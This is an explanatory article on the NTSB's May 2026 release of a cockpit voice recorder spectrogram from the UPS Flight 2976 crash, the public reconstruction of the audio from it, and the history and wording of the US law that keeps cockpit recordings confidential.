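# Cockpit voice recorder confidentiality law and the UPS Flight 2976 spectrogram

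## The UPS 2976 crash and the spectrogram published in May 2026

A cockpit voice recorder (CVR) is a crash-protected device that records speech and other sounds in an aircraft's cockpit. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and listens to these recordings after a crash. Federal law bars the NTSB from publishing the recordings, so the public gets a written transcript instead. In May 2026, while investigating the crash of a UPS cargo jet, the NTSB published a transcript and a spectrogram, which is a picture of sound. Within about two days, members of the public had used the spectrogram to reconstruct approximate audio of the pilots' last half minute and posted it online, and the NTSB had closed its entire online archive of investigation files.

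### The crash

UPS Flight 2976 was a cargo flight from Louisville, Kentucky, to Honolulu, operated with an MD-11F, the freighter version of a three-engine McDonnell Douglas widebody jet. At about 5:14 p.m. on 4 November 2025, just after the pilots raised the nose for takeoff, the left engine broke off the wing along with its pylon, the structure that holds the engine in place. The aircraft climbed to only about 30 feet, as measured by its radio altimeter, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. It cleared the fence beyond the runway, hit the roof of a UPS warehouse with its left landing gear, and crashed into a storage yard and two other buildings, including a petroleum recycling facility.

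The crash killed the three crew members and twelve people on the ground, and injured more than twenty others. One of the twelve died 51 days after the accident, as NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) told the families in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*. The NTSB issued its preliminary report before that death, so the report gives a total of fourteen dead. Some NTSB pages still list eleven deaths on the ground for the same reason.

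Investigators found fatigue cracks, which grow under repeated loading, in the fittings that joined the rear of the pylon to the wing. At the time of the events described here, the NTSB had issued neither a final report nor a finding of probable cause, according to Ryan (2026) in the AVweb article *NTSB Temporarily Pulls Public Docket System*. In closing remarks at its May hearing, the NTSB (2026) said it hoped to have answers by May 2027.

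### The agency, the recorder and the docket

The NTSB is an independent agency that Congress has charged with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other modes of transport. At the end of an investigation, it determines the probable cause and may recommend changes to prevent another accident. It does not determine fault or legal liability, and Homendy reminded the hearing that nobody could ask witnesses about either.

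The NTSB invites organisations with relevant technical knowledge to join its investigations as "parties". In the UPS case these included the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aviation, UPS, Boeing, the engine maker GE Aerospace and the pilots' union. Specialists from the parties work in groups under an NTSB chairman, and one group's task was to transcribe the CVR. Some people from outside the agency therefore hear a cockpit recording as participants in the investigation.

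An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores measurements, and a CVR, which stores sound. The flight data recorder on this aircraft logged about 450 measurements, including the altitude figure above. Investigators recovered both recorders from the wreckage and downloaded their contents at the NTSB's laboratory in Washington. The CVR held about two hours and four minutes of audio, including the whole accident flight.

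Todd Inman, the Board member at the crash site, called that audio "good quality" at a press briefing three days after the crash, according to AVweb's *NTSB Friday Updates on UPS MD-11 Crash*. He said the takeoff run was uneventful until a repeating bell began about 37 seconds after the crew applied takeoff thrust. The bell continued for 25 seconds, until the recording ended. The last half minute is well under one per cent of what was on the CVR, but it covers more or less the entire emergency.

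NTSB staff listen to cockpit audio in soundproofed rooms at the agency's headquarters. When reporters visited one of these rooms in January 2026, NTSB engineer Chris Babcock told them that staff work there to give "a really high level of protection to the actual audio" (*The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*, an NPR story published by Michigan Public).

Most of the other evidence ends up in public. For each investigation the NTSB keeps a public docket, an online file of factual reports and evidence that anyone can read. The NTSB's *Investigative Hearing* (2026), the web page for the UPS hearing, listed factual reports, photographs and other investigative materials in the docket. Outsiders can read the evidence before the agency has drawn its conclusions, and later check those conclusions against it. Godlewski described the usual practice for cockpit sound in *NTSB*, an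 article for the aviation magazine FLYING: a docket often contains a transcript of the CVR but never the recording.

### What a spectrogram is

A spectrogram is an image of sound with time on one axis and frequency, which is roughly what we hear as pitch, on the other. Colour or brightness shows how loud each frequency is at each moment. If time runs from left to right, a steady whistle appears as a thin horizontal line. A bang contains many frequencies at once and appears as a vertical stripe, while a voice appears as a stack of wavering bands that shift as the vowels change.

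A spectrogram is different from the jagged waveform that audio software usually displays, although some press accounts of the UPS case confused the two. A waveform shows sound as a single line that rises and falls, while a spectrogram separates the sound into its component frequencies. This helps investigators because a faint tone that a listener would lose under engine noise may still be visible as a line. NTSB staff made the UPS spectrograms to identify a ringing sound in the cockpit that they could not explain.

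The colour at each point of a spectrogram represents a measurement of the sound, and a large, detailed spectrogram contains a great many of them. Whether anyone can reconstruct the sound from the image depends on how much of the original these measurements preserve and what they leave out.

### The hearing and the release

On 19 and 20 May 2026, the NTSB held an investigative hearing on the crash in its Washington boardroom to take sworn testimony on particular issues. Anyone could watch in person or by livestream, but only Board members, investigators, witnesses and the parties could take part. NTSB technical staff questioned each witness panel first, followed by the parties and then the Board members.

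The first day covered how airlines, Boeing and the regulator report and follow up on problems that mechanics find during maintenance and inspections. The second covered the design of engine pylons. Neither subject had much to do with cockpit sound, but the spectrogram became public because the agency opened the docket on the morning of the first day, and the docket contained the evidence from every branch of the investigation. Jalopnik's *Crashed UPS Plane's Flight Crew's Final Words Extracted From A PDF* counted about 2,000 pages of documents. Skores's CNN article *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit* reported that they included a transcript of the CVR and a PDF analyzing a spectrogram made from its audio. The docket also included video of the engine coming off the wing.

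Scott Manley, an engineer and pilot who makes YouTube videos, noticed the PDF on 20 May, the second day of the hearing. He posted on X that the NTSB does not release cockpit recordings but had released an image of a spectrogram in this case. He doubted that this was wise, since "you can probably reconstruct a lot of audio" from the data in it. In *Feds unwittingly leak pilots' pre-crash conversation*, an article for the technology site The Register, Claburn (2026) treated Manley's public post as a warning to the agency.

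Some of Manley's followers took it as a challenge and worked quickly, several apparently using AI coding tools. At least one person who succeeded kept the result private, but others posted theirs on X and Reddit. Manley later said that he had not meant to start this. He told NPR that his mistake had been "to idly speculate in public" about something with possible legal consequences, and that he could have tried the method himself first or told the NTSB. He also thought that the agency should not have published the images.

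The clip CNN described covered the last 30 seconds of the flight, as the pilots struggled with the damaged aircraft. It had background noise and echoes. It also included sound from NTSB tests on another aircraft, which suggests that the PDF contained spectrograms of those tests as well as the one from the accident.

Other re-creations were circulating at the same time, including one Claburn mentions that combined a flight simulator with the text of the transcript. A computer reading a transcript aloud reproduces the pilots' words but not their voices. The audio reconstructed from the spectrogram was approximate, but people computed it from measurements of the actual sound in the cockpit. Godlewski's article blurred this difference. Its headline called the recordings "fabricated", and a caption credited the NTSB with the claim that people had used AI to animate the crash transcripts. The agency's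 notice contains no such claim, and the body of the article correctly describes audio reconstructed from sound spectrum images.

### The notice of 21 May

The NTSB (2026) posted its notice on X on Thursday 21 May at 7:07 p.m. UTC, a little over two days after opening the docket. The same text appeared on the agency's website, where a *Docket Status* page replaced the files. The agency acknowledged that advances in image recognition and computation had enabled people to "reconstruct approximations of cockpit voice recorder audio from sound spectrum imagery". It said that it does not release cockpit recordings and that federal law prohibits their release because of the "highly sensitive nature of verbal communications inside the cockpit". The notice added that the docket system would be unavailable while the agency examined the problem and looked for solutions.

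The closure cut off the public documents of thousands of investigations, most of them unrelated to the Louisville crash. In its notice, the NTSB referred to imagery released in its "investigations", with UPS 2976 as one example, which helps to explain the scope of the closure. The agency had long published spectrograms, and it could not know which other dockets contained images from which speech could be recovered until someone had checked the archive. CNN called the step rare and NPR called it unprecedented. In replies to the notice, people immediately complained that the agency had taken a whole repository of public records offline, while Manley thanked the NTSB for looking into the matter. The agency has since restored most of the dockets.

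Explaining the picture's publication, a spokesperson told CNN that the agency had shown its work in this way for years and that "nobody was aware that you can recreate audio from a picture". It is plausible that the people who prepared the docket were unaware of this, and nothing that has come out contradicts it, but the statement is wrong as a general claim. Claburn pointed to a 1984 research paper on estimating a signal from the kind of information a spectrogram shows, and was unimpressed by Homendy's description of the technology as "emerging". The main change by 2026 was that a person needed to know very little to try it.

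Homendy called it "deeply troubling" that people could extract CVR audio from data the agency shares to help the public understand an accident. She urged X, Reddit and other platforms to remove the posts. Reconstructions of the pilots' last words were still on X when Claburn's article came out late on Friday 22 May, Washington time.

In its notice, the NTSB restated the ban on releasing recordings but neither conceded nor denied that publishing the spectrogram had breached the ban. The recording itself had never left the agency's control, and the transcript, which the NTSB routinely publishes, had already made the pilots' words public. People used the spectrogram to recover the sound of the pilots' voices, and that sound can change how a listener judges a crew. Manley said that the pilots seemed calmer and more professional in the reconstructed audio than in the transcript. The NTSB withheld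 the recording, as the law requires, but published a picture from which strangers could recover much of its last 30 seconds, which raises the question of whether the agency kept the recording confidential.

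## How Congress came to protect cockpit recordings

The ban that the NTSB cited in its notice is older than some coverage of the UPS case suggested. The NPR story published by Michigan Public traced it to the 1988 crash of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 and the embarrassment that followed when the cockpit audio came out. That crash did lead Congress to act in 1990, but the source notes to section 1114 of Title 49 of the United States Code date the ban, in subsection (c), to 14 October 1982 and describe the 1990 text as a restatement. The NTSB was therefore already under the ban when Flight 1141 crashed, and the tape reached television by a route the ban did not cover.

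### From agency policy to statute

The Federal Aviation Agency, forerunner of the Federal Aviation Administration, first required airliners to carry CVRs in 1964. The year before, the pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), had warned that recordings would violate personal privacy and that employers and regulators would use them against crews, according to *Cockpit Image Recorders Not Needed Or Wanted* (2004), an article in the union's magazine, *Air Line Pilot*. ALPA wanted a rule that limited the use of recordings to accident investigation and kept them from the public. The agency partly agreed. It promised not to use recordings in penalty cases and let airlines install a control for erasing the tape, but said it could not bind the courts, according to *Written Statement of Christopher Julius, NTSB* (2004).

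The public could request the recordings under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, which requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks unless an exemption applies. In 1968 the NTSB adopted a regulation that it would publish a transcript of the pertinent communications but never the tape. It relied on an exemption that Congress narrowed in 1976, and according to Julius, this left the agency without authority to refuse a FOIA request for cockpit material. Francis (2004) goes further in *Pilots, Politicians, and the Art of Influencing Policy*, another ALPA article, saying that until 1982 the law compelled the NTSB to give recordings to news media and consumer groups on request. That may describe the agency's legal exposure, but Julius states that the NTSB has never authorised the release of a recording.

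Congress closed this gap in *Public Law 97-309* (1982), a bill that extended a federal aviation insurance programme for five years. Its second section ordered the NTSB to withhold cockpit recordings and transcripts, "in whole or in part", of conversations among the flight crew and with ground stations. The order applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so a FOIA request could no longer force the NTSB to release this material. An exception required the NTSB to publish the portions of a transcript that it considered relevant and pertinent to the accident. In effect, the law made the agency's practice since 1968 binding.

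The exception required the NTSB to publish those portions at its public hearing, and no later than 60 days after the accident. Under that rule, the UPS transcript would have been due by 3 January 2026, more than four months before the hearing, when the public had little from the investigation besides a preliminary report. Congress dropped the deadline in 1990. Julius quotes Senate Report 101-450, which explained that cockpit information should come out "in the context of the rest of the accident investigation". Since then, the NTSB has had to release the relevant parts of a transcript at the hearing or, if it holds none, when it publishes most of the other factual reports. ALPA had sought the extra delay and counted it as a success.

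### Delta Flight 1141

On 31 August 1988 a Delta Boeing 727 crashed on takeoff from Dallas-Fort Worth International Airport, killing 14 of the 108 people on board. All three men in the cockpit survived. The crew had failed to extend the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed, and the system that should have warned them did not go off.

Minutes before takeoff, the cockpit crew had been chatting about the presidential election and earlier airline crashes with Dixie Dunn, a flight attendant who was among those killed. One of them said they had forgotten to discuss the flight attendants' dating habits, which would have given the media a "juicy tidbit" if they crashed. He was referring to a Continental jet that had crashed in Denver the previous November, whose crew had discussed a colleague's dating habits. Another said they had to leave something for their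 wives and children to listen to.

The Delta crew's joke about the media soon came true. In September 1988, the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Crash Investigators Talk With Flight 1141's Injured Co-Pilot* reported that the Denver Post had just printed the Continental remarks, which the official transcript omitted. The Washington Post had learned of the joke from someone who had heard the tape.

The NTSB had left the Delta conversation out of its transcript too. The Deseret News reported in August 1989, the week the full conversation came out, that the agency had omitted 10 minutes of a 30-minute recording because it did not consider them pertinent. Accounts differ on how the recording was released. Robert Sumwalt, an airline pilot who later chaired the NTSB, wrote in an article for Informa Markets that a Dallas television station fought for a year to get it under FOIA and that a judge ordered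 the NTSB to release it. According to Julius, the NTSB had already returned the original to Delta, and a Texas state court ordered Delta to release it to a local station. Julius is more likely to be right, because FOIA suits against federal agencies are heard in federal court and the 1982 act had already exempted cockpit recordings from FOIA. Francis also attributes the release to a state judge.

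Local and national television then played the tape, including the jokes and the screams just before the crash. The manager of ALPA's legal department recalled pilots' outrage at hearing it on the six o'clock news. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that the NTSB's members voted 5–0 that week to express regret at the judge's order. A shorter item, Los Angeles Times' *Release of Air Crash Tapes Opposed*, reported the Board's view that confidentiality served safety and quoted one member, who described the alternative as "the lurid entertainment of the public". The vote signalled support for the law that ALPA and the Federal Aviation Administration wanted. Delta had already fired all three crew members the month before the broadcast.

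### What the 1990 act added

The 1982 act bound only the NTSB, so a court could still order an airline to hand over a tape. In the *Independent Safety Board Act Amendments of 1990*, Congress kept the ban on the NTSB in nearly the same words and added rules for litigation. A judge now had to review a recording privately before letting a party to a lawsuit obtain it. The judge also had to find that the available transcripts did not give that party enough information for a fair trial, and that the recording was needed to provide it. A protective order then had to limit the recording's use to the case and access to people who needed it for the case. If a party wanted to use the recording as evidence, the court had to place it under seal.

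According to Francis, ALPA had drafted legislation and wanted much more than Congress passed, including a ban on any use of recordings by litigants or against the pilots involved. Political resistance and concern about the constitutional right to a fair trial defeated these proposals. In his signing statement, President Bush (1990) agreed that the material needed protection from "sensationalism" but urged courts to give litigants prompt and complete disclosure. Congress also left employers free to use recordings in disciplinary cases. In 2004 ALPA was still relying on its contracts with individual airlines to prevent this.

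In 1993 a federal court in Colorado applied the ban on releasing recordings and upheld the NTSB's refusal to provide a copy of the one from the 1991 crash of United Airlines Flight 585. Congress extended the rule to video recorders in 2000 and amended it again in 2018, but publishing transcripts while withholding the audio had been policy since 1968 and law since 1982.

### Why publish the words and withhold the voice?

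Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which sets international standards for accident investigation, treated recordings and transcripts alike in the edition that Julius described in 2004. The investigating country was not to release either for purposes other than the investigation unless the benefit outweighed the harm to current and future investigations, although its final report could include the parts needed for the analysis. The United States formally notified other countries that its law differed. Julius noted that American law favours public access to information, which helps to explain why Congress ordered any publication at all. The explanation for why Congress limited publication to the words must therefore lie in the reasons for secrecy.

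Homendy, responding to the UPS audio, gave the integrity of investigations as one reason for the law. This is a good reason to delay release, because people who hear a few dramatic seconds before investigators have finished may settle on a cause too early. People who read a few dramatic lines may do the same, so Congress tied the transcript's release to the hearing or the factual reports. The ban on audio, however, never expires, even after the NTSB has published its final report and there is nothing left to prejudge.

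In the longer term, pilots who expected to end up on television might also be less willing to work beside a microphone. Sumwalt once flew with a captain who insisted on covering it with a rubber crutch tip, presumably so that nobody would learn what he had been saying. If more pilots did something similar, investigators would lose evidence. That is a serious safety argument for the ban, though one captain is slim support for it. It also leaves the treatment of transcripts puzzling, because in 1963 ALPA feared that recordings would be used for discipline and enforcement, and a transcript serves those purposes about as well as a tape. Pilots' acceptance explains the different treatment mainly as a compromise, in which they tolerated publication of the relevant words in exchange for keeping the recordings off the air.

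The crew's privacy covers both what they said and how they sounded. The relevance test protects much of what they said, since the NTSB can leave unrelated conversation out of the published transcript. The NTSB justifies the ban by the sensitivity of cockpit conversation, both in its May notice and on its page *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, but a transcript can also reveal sensitive conversation. Much of the Delta crew's embarrassment came from their words, which newspapers could print without the audio. Privacy therefore explains why recordings are treated differently from transcripts only if the sound of the crew's voices is itself private.

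Releasing transcripts but withholding audio fits the families' interests much better. A widow can choose not to read a transcript, but she may hear her husband's voice on the evening news without warning. According to AVweb's *On The Fly…*, pilots and families protested in 2006 when a judge decided to play the cockpit recording from United Airlines Flight 93, which was hijacked on 11 September 2001, at the trial of Zacarias Moussaoui. But the statute makes no exception for crews who survive, as Delta's did, or for families who want the public to hear the recording.

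Officials have also repeatedly cited sensationalism as a reason for confidentiality. Bush used the word in 1990, and in a 1999 House debate published by govinfo, a speaker defended confidentiality for video recorders by saying that nobody should release their contents for "sensational purposes". This concern applies more to audio than to transcripts, because broadcasters have much less use for a page of dialogue than for a scream. Transcripts can still be dramatized. The stage play *Charlie Victor Romeo*, later a film, used them to re-create the last minutes of six flights, but audiences heard actors, so no family had to hear a relative's voice.

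### The Challenger tape

American judges examined the difference between a voice and its transcript most closely in a case about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven astronauts. About six weeks later, NASA recovered a tape of their voices from the ocean floor. When a New York Times reporter requested it under FOIA, NASA supplied a transcript and withheld the tape. NASA could not use the statute on cockpit recordings, which binds the NTSB, so it had to rely on FOIA's Exemption 6. This exemption covers personnel files, medical files and "similar files" whose disclosure would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy.

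The Times and NASA agreed that the tape captured the astronauts' inflections, which the transcript lacked. The Times argued that the inflections contained important information and that the public could use the tape to check NASA's conclusion that the crew had no warning. NASA replied that it was withholding the tape because the inflections were personal to the astronauts.

A trial judge ordered NASA to release the tape in 1987, ruling that it was not a "similar file". The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that ruling by six votes to five on 7 December 1990, nine days after Bush signed the new NTSB law. In *New York Times Company v. National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (1990), Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote for the majority that a file meets this first test if it contains information about a particular individual, and that the inflection of someone's voice at a particular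 moment is such information. He compared the transcript to the libretto of a Verdi opera, which is no substitute for hearing the performance. He also cited the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, in which three astronauts died in their capsule. The Times had reported their last words from NASA's description of the tape, including a "hysterical shout", and Ginsburg thought the horror in the actual voices would have conveyed still more.

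The five dissenters would have protected only personal information about the subject of a file. They considered the subject here to be the operation of the shuttle, and said the astronauts had merely made the recording. Ginsburg answered that a file's subject depends on what someone wants to learn from it. NASA had retrieved this tape to find out what the crew had known.

The majority had decided only that a voice could qualify for protection. In *New York Times Co. v. NASA* (1991), the trial judge, Norma Holloway Johnson, still had to weigh privacy against the public interest, and this time she ruled for NASA. The astronauts' words were technical and already public, but the sound of their voices was an "intimate detail" because it would hurt their families to hear people they loved speaking just before they died. The families would also face calls from reporters and might hear the tape whenever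 someone played it near them.

Johnson weighed the families' privacy only against what the tape could teach the public about how the government operated. NASA staff who had listened to it swore that they could hear no background sound except the rocket boosters. She wrote that even if the astronauts' voices showed they knew they were about to die, this would reveal nothing about how NASA operated. AJR's *The Press & the Law*, a column in a journalism magazine, objected that she had applied the privacy exemption broadly, to shield families from distress and restrain intrusive reporting. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP) says that the government has routinely relied on the privacy of surviving relatives since the Challenger litigation.

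Johnson's account of the families' interest is the best justification for the line Congress drew in 1982. Her account of the public interest is harder to apply to an airliner. The Challenger tape had almost no background sound, whereas the UPS recording had the bell and the unexplained ringing. Such sounds may bear on the cause of a crash, and outsiders could in principle help explain them. Johnson was also weighing the facts about one tape. The NTSB cannot decide case by case, because Congress set the balance in advance for every cockpit recording from an accident or incident the agency investigates.

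### The case for letting the public listen

In January 2000 the NBC programme Dateline broadcast part of the cockpit recording from American Airlines Flight 965, which had crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Unknown people outside the NTSB had released the recording. The agency's chairman, Jim Hall, said the broadcast did nothing for aviation safety and sensationalised a tragedy. The next month Arthur Alan Wolk, a lawyer in air-crash cases, published a rebuttal, *NTSB Chairman Fails to Understand Why Privacy Relating to Cockpit Voice Recorder* (Wolk, 2000), arguing that the confidentiality law had nothing to do with safety. According to Wolk, tapes had caught pilots talking about women and cars at critical moments. This embarrassed the airlines, the pilots' union and a government that was not enforcing its own ban on idle talk, and the union had lobbied Congress for secrecy. Wolk thought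 exposing such conduct would make flying safer in the long run, because pilots and the public would discuss it.

Wolk is right about the lobbying, which ALPA's own magazine describes with some pride, but his claim about safety goes too far. The NTSB adopted its policy 14 years before Congress made it law, and its members defended secrecy on safety grounds in 1989. The recorder can also deter unprofessional behaviour without public release of the audio. Sumwalt was a new private pilot when an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed into a cornfield short of the runway at Charlotte, killing 72 people. Its crew had chatted about buying cars and the stock market during the approach. He later suspected that the cockpit microphone had made him a more disciplined airline pilot, because he did not want his family *reading* about unprofessional behaviour of his own.

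A transcript can have this effect only if it includes the chatter, which the Delta 1141 transcript left out. The NTSB first treated the conversation as non-pertinent, but in its final report, published less than two months after the broadcast, it found that the crew's extensive conversation unrelated to their duties had reduced their vigilance. Sumwalt concluded that the conversation had been pertinent. Whether or not the broadcast influenced the NTSB, the episode is a good argument for letting someone outside the agency check what it leaves out, but a weaker one for publishing audio, since a complete transcript would have exposed the same omission.

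The ban is harder to defend against Manley's remark that the UPS crew sounded calmer than their transcript suggested. Readers of a transcript have to imagine the tone, and if they imagine panic, they may think less of pilots who stayed composed. The ban then hurts the crew's reputation, which their privacy is partly supposed to protect. However, this is one pilot's impression of approximate sound, and Manley says he understands why the NTSB keeps recordings of a crew's final moments private. The agency could also describe a crew's tone in words, as NASA did after the Apollo 1 fire, but the public would then have to trust its description. Manley's point is a better argument for giving families a say in whether a recording is released than for releasing every recording. Under the present statute, the NTSB could not publish the UPS recording even if all three pilots' families asked it to.

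## What the statute forbids and what it orders published

The families' wishes make no difference because Congress left the NTSB no choice about releasing cockpit audio. The rule is in section 1114 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, which governs what the agency does with the information it collects. By default, subsection (a) requires the NTSB to give the public a copy of any record, information or investigation it has received, if someone makes an identifiable request and pays a reasonable cost. There are exceptions for trade secrets in (b), cockpit recordings in (c), recordings from surface vehicles such as trains in (d), and foreign investigations in (f). FOIA's exemptions and any other federal law that protects information from disclosure also apply.

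Unless one of these exceptions applies, anyone who asks for a record can have it. The exact wording of Section 1114(c) therefore determines how much cockpit sound the NTSB must keep secret.

### The ban

Paragraph (1) forbids the NTSB to "disclose publicly any part of" a cockpit voice or video recorder recording, or of a transcript of oral communications among the flight crew and ground stations. The ban applies to recordings and transcripts related to an accident or incident that the NTSB has investigated. Because the ban covers any part, the NTSB may not publish even one second of the bell from the two-hour UPS recording. The ban covers only public disclosure, so the NTSB may still play a recording for the parties' specialists who help transcribe it.

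The ban also covers aircraft other than airliners. At the hearing recorded in NTSB's *Public Hearing Concerning Aviation Image Recording* (2004), a representative of regional airlines asked whether it would apply to general aviation (private and other non-airline flying) if those operators ever had to carry recorders. Christopher Julius, the NTSB lawyer, said it would.

The phrase "of oral communications" comes right after "transcript", but it could also modify "recording". If it does, the ban covers only recorded speech, and the NTSB could release the sound of an engine or an alarm. The NTSB reads the ban as covering all the audio. Julius left the phrase out when he quoted the rule on recordings at the hearing, and the agency's page on recorders describes a ban on releasing any part of the audio. The agency's reading is better because the same sentence covers video. A cockpit video would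 mostly show hands, switches and instruments, and Congress is very unlikely to have meant to protect it only while somebody was speaking.

The ban also has no expiry date, although Congress put one on another secrecy rule in the same section. Under subsection (f), the NTSB must keep the records of its part in a foreign investigation secret only until the investigating country issues its final report or two years pass after the accident, whichever comes first. Congress added that limit in 1996 and has since revised the rules on cockpit recordings twice without adding a similar one.

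### The duty to publish

Paragraph (2) contains the exception to the ban, and it is an order. The NTSB "shall make public" certain material that it decides is relevant to the accident or incident. The material consists of:

- passages from a transcript;
- written descriptions of what a video recorder captured;
- still images taken from a video recorder's footage.

The NTSB decides which parts of a transcript are relevant, and section 1114 contains no test for relevance. The agency must publish the parts it considers relevant, and paragraph (1) bans it from publishing the rest. When it left the Delta 1141 crew's chatter out of its transcript, it was deciding relevance, the only real choice the law gave it.

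The NTSB's web page for people making FOIA requests, *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal*, is looser than the statute. The page, updated in September 2025, states that the agency "may release a CVR transcript (edited or unedited)". But the statute requires the NTSB to publish the relevant parts, and allows it to publish an unedited transcript only if it has judged every line relevant. The page also cites paragraph (1) for this power, although Congress moved the exception out of that paragraph in 2018.

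The NTSB must publish all of this material at its public hearing or, if it holds none, when most of the other factual reports enter the public docket. The NTSB released the UPS transcript on the first morning of the hearing, as the law required. It released the spectrogram the same morning, but paragraph (2) did not require this, because an image made from sound is not on the list.

The duty to publish is subject to the trade secret rules in subsection (b). A transcript or still image could in principle reveal confidential details of a manufacturer's equipment. The NTSB can still disclose this information publicly to protect health and safety, but it must first notify the people concerned and let them comment, unless the delay would be harmful.

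Paragraph (3) leaves the NTSB free to refer to recorder information "at any time" in making safety recommendations, though referring to the information is different from playing the audio. If a recording revealed a dangerous fault in the first week of an investigation, the agency could tell airlines what it had learned without waiting months for a hearing.

Julius told the 2004 hearing that these were the only exceptions to the ban. But three days after the UPS crash, the NTSB's Inman described the bell to reporters in a briefing that was neither a transcript nor a safety recommendation. The briefing was lawful only if a spoken summary is not "part" of a recording or transcript. That reading is sensible, and it means the NTSB already treats some information from a recording as outside the ban.

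### How video came into the law

Until 2000 the section covered only voice recorders. The NTSB asked Congress to add video before cameras became common in cockpits. Julius quoted the agency's concern that a "lack of statutory protection for video technology would serve to limit its acceptance" by pilots and airlines. The Senate Commerce Committee's report on the bill, *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments* (2000), noted that the measure neither required nor endorsed new recording equipment, but would protect the recordings if such equipment were installed.

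The amendment, enacted in November 2000, changed "cockpit voice recorder" to "cockpit voice or video recorder" throughout Section 1114(c). It also created subsection (d), which applies similar rules to voice and video recorders in other forms of transport. The NTSB could not release video footage to the public, but it had to publish any relevant "written depiction of visual information", such as a description of a pilot's hand movements, as the counterpart to a voice transcript.

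At the 2004 hearing, Steve Wallace of the Federal Aviation Administration doubted that video would be easy to transcribe. He said transcripts mostly contain words and fairly specific sounds, whereas a description of somebody's movements would be subjective. Julius left the details to the NTSB's technical staff but was confident they could do it. Wallace also asked about small aircraft on which a camera might be the only recorder, replacing the flight data recorder as well. Julius proposed treating the camera like a CVR, but acknowledged that the measurements transcribed from its recordings raised a separate issue.

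That exchange concerned a problem similar to that of the UPS spectrogram, which also presents measurements taken from a protected recording. A written list of instrument readings taken from video at least resembles a "written depiction of visual information", but Congress created no such category for measurements of sound.

Publishing only words proved too restrictive for video, and in December 2017 a group of senators led by John Thune introduced a bill to allow still images. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Bipartisan NTSB Reauthorization Aims to Modernize and Enhance Transparency* gave the purpose as increasing transparency about the circumstances of accidents. In October 2018 Congress enacted, with slight changes, the wording of Section 4, "Still images", of the U.S. Senate's *National Transportation Safety Board Reauthorization Act* (2017).

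The 2018 amendment moved the exception into its own paragraph, added still images to it, and required both the images and the written depictions to come from a video recorder. Between 2000 and 2018, the NTSB had to publish relevant written depictions of "visual information," but the statute did not specify the source of that information. A spectrogram would have been an awkward fit even under the earlier wording, because it is an image made from sound and not a written description of something visual.

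Since a still image can show a face, the amendment also added subsection (g). Before the NTSB publishes a still image from a video recorder, it must take appropriate action to protect information that "readily identifies an individual, including a decedent". Congress did not specify a method, but blurring a face or cropping the picture are obvious options. The protection is limited, since anyone who knows who was flying can usually work out who sat in which seat. More importantly for the UPS case, (g) applies only to still images from video. A voice can identify a person as readily as a face, but the section does not require the NTSB to disguise voices, presumably because Congress assumed that the agency would never publish them.

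The senators' bill went further than the resulting law. One clause would have barred federal agencies from publishing legally protected information they received from the NTSB. Congress did not add that clause to section 1114. The provisions on foreign investigations and on safety information that companies volunteer already bind other agencies that receive material from the NTSB, but section 1114(c) names only the NTSB.

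Congress revised the NTSB's legislation again in May 2024. *The NTSB and the FAA Reauthorization Act* (2024), a summary of the main changes by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists a power to require operators, manufacturers and their suppliers to hand over any recorder or recorded information relevant to an accident, along with whatever the NTSB needs to read it. The summary lists no changes to the rules on publishing cockpit recordings.

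The table shows how Section 1114(c) treats each kind of material. The dates are those of the acts that introduced each rule.

| Material | Treatment | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Audio from a CVR | The NTSB may not publish any part. | 1982 |
| Transcript | The NTSB must publish the parts it decides are relevant and withhold the rest. | 1982 |
| Video from a cockpit recorder | The NTSB may not publish any part as video. | 2000 |
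| Still image from video | The NTSB must publish it if it decides the image is relevant, after protecting identities under (g). | 2018 |
| Written description of video | The NTSB must publish it if it decides the description is relevant. | 2000 |
| Image made from audio | Silence: the text does not mention it. | – |

The statute does not address the case in the last row, an image made from audio, and the two possible readings lead to opposite results. If the image counts as part of a recording, paragraph (1) forbids the NTSB to publish it, and the exception for still images does not help because it covers only video. If the image does not count, the ban does not apply, and the NTSB has to treat it like any other record in its files. Congress wrote a compromise for video that lets the public see relevant pictures while preserving some privacy for the people in them, but it has never written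 one for sound.

### Requests under the Freedom of Information Act

The ban in the 1982 act expressly overrode all other laws. Congress dropped the override wording when it reorganised title 49 in 1994 because, according to the notes to the U.S. Code, it was surplus. The ban still blocks FOIA requests for recordings, now through Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute protects.

FOIA's Exemption 3 covers only some secrecy laws. According to *Chevron and FOIA Exemption 3 Statutes*, an article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, the law must leave the agency no discretion, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of matter. The cockpit ban meets the first and strictest of these conditions because the NTSB "may not" disclose a recording. A statute enacted since 2009 must also mention Exemption 3 by name to qualify. The cockpit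 ban predates this requirement, but a new law on images made from sound would probably have to meet it.

The leading case on cockpit audio is *McGilvra v. National Transp. Safety Bd* (Carrigan, 1993). Jack McGilvra sued the NTSB for a copy of the tape from United Flight 585 under both FOIA and the provision, now section 1154, on obtaining recordings in lawsuits. According to Notice & Comment, the court recognised the disclosure ban as an Exemption 3 statute. Under Exemption 3, a judge asks only whether the other statute qualifies and whether it covers the record, so the NTSB avoided the weighing of privacy against public interest that NASA had faced over the Challenger tape.

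A court decided a 2019 case on the second of those questions. The law firm of Arthur Alan Wolk, who had attacked the confidentiality rules in 2000, wanted records from seven accident investigations, including a cockpit video that a passenger had made with a mobile phone. The NTSB refused to release the video, saying that "cockpit voice or video recorder recording" included a phone video. It asked the court to defer to this reading under the *Chevron* doctrine, by which judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court has since abandoned it.

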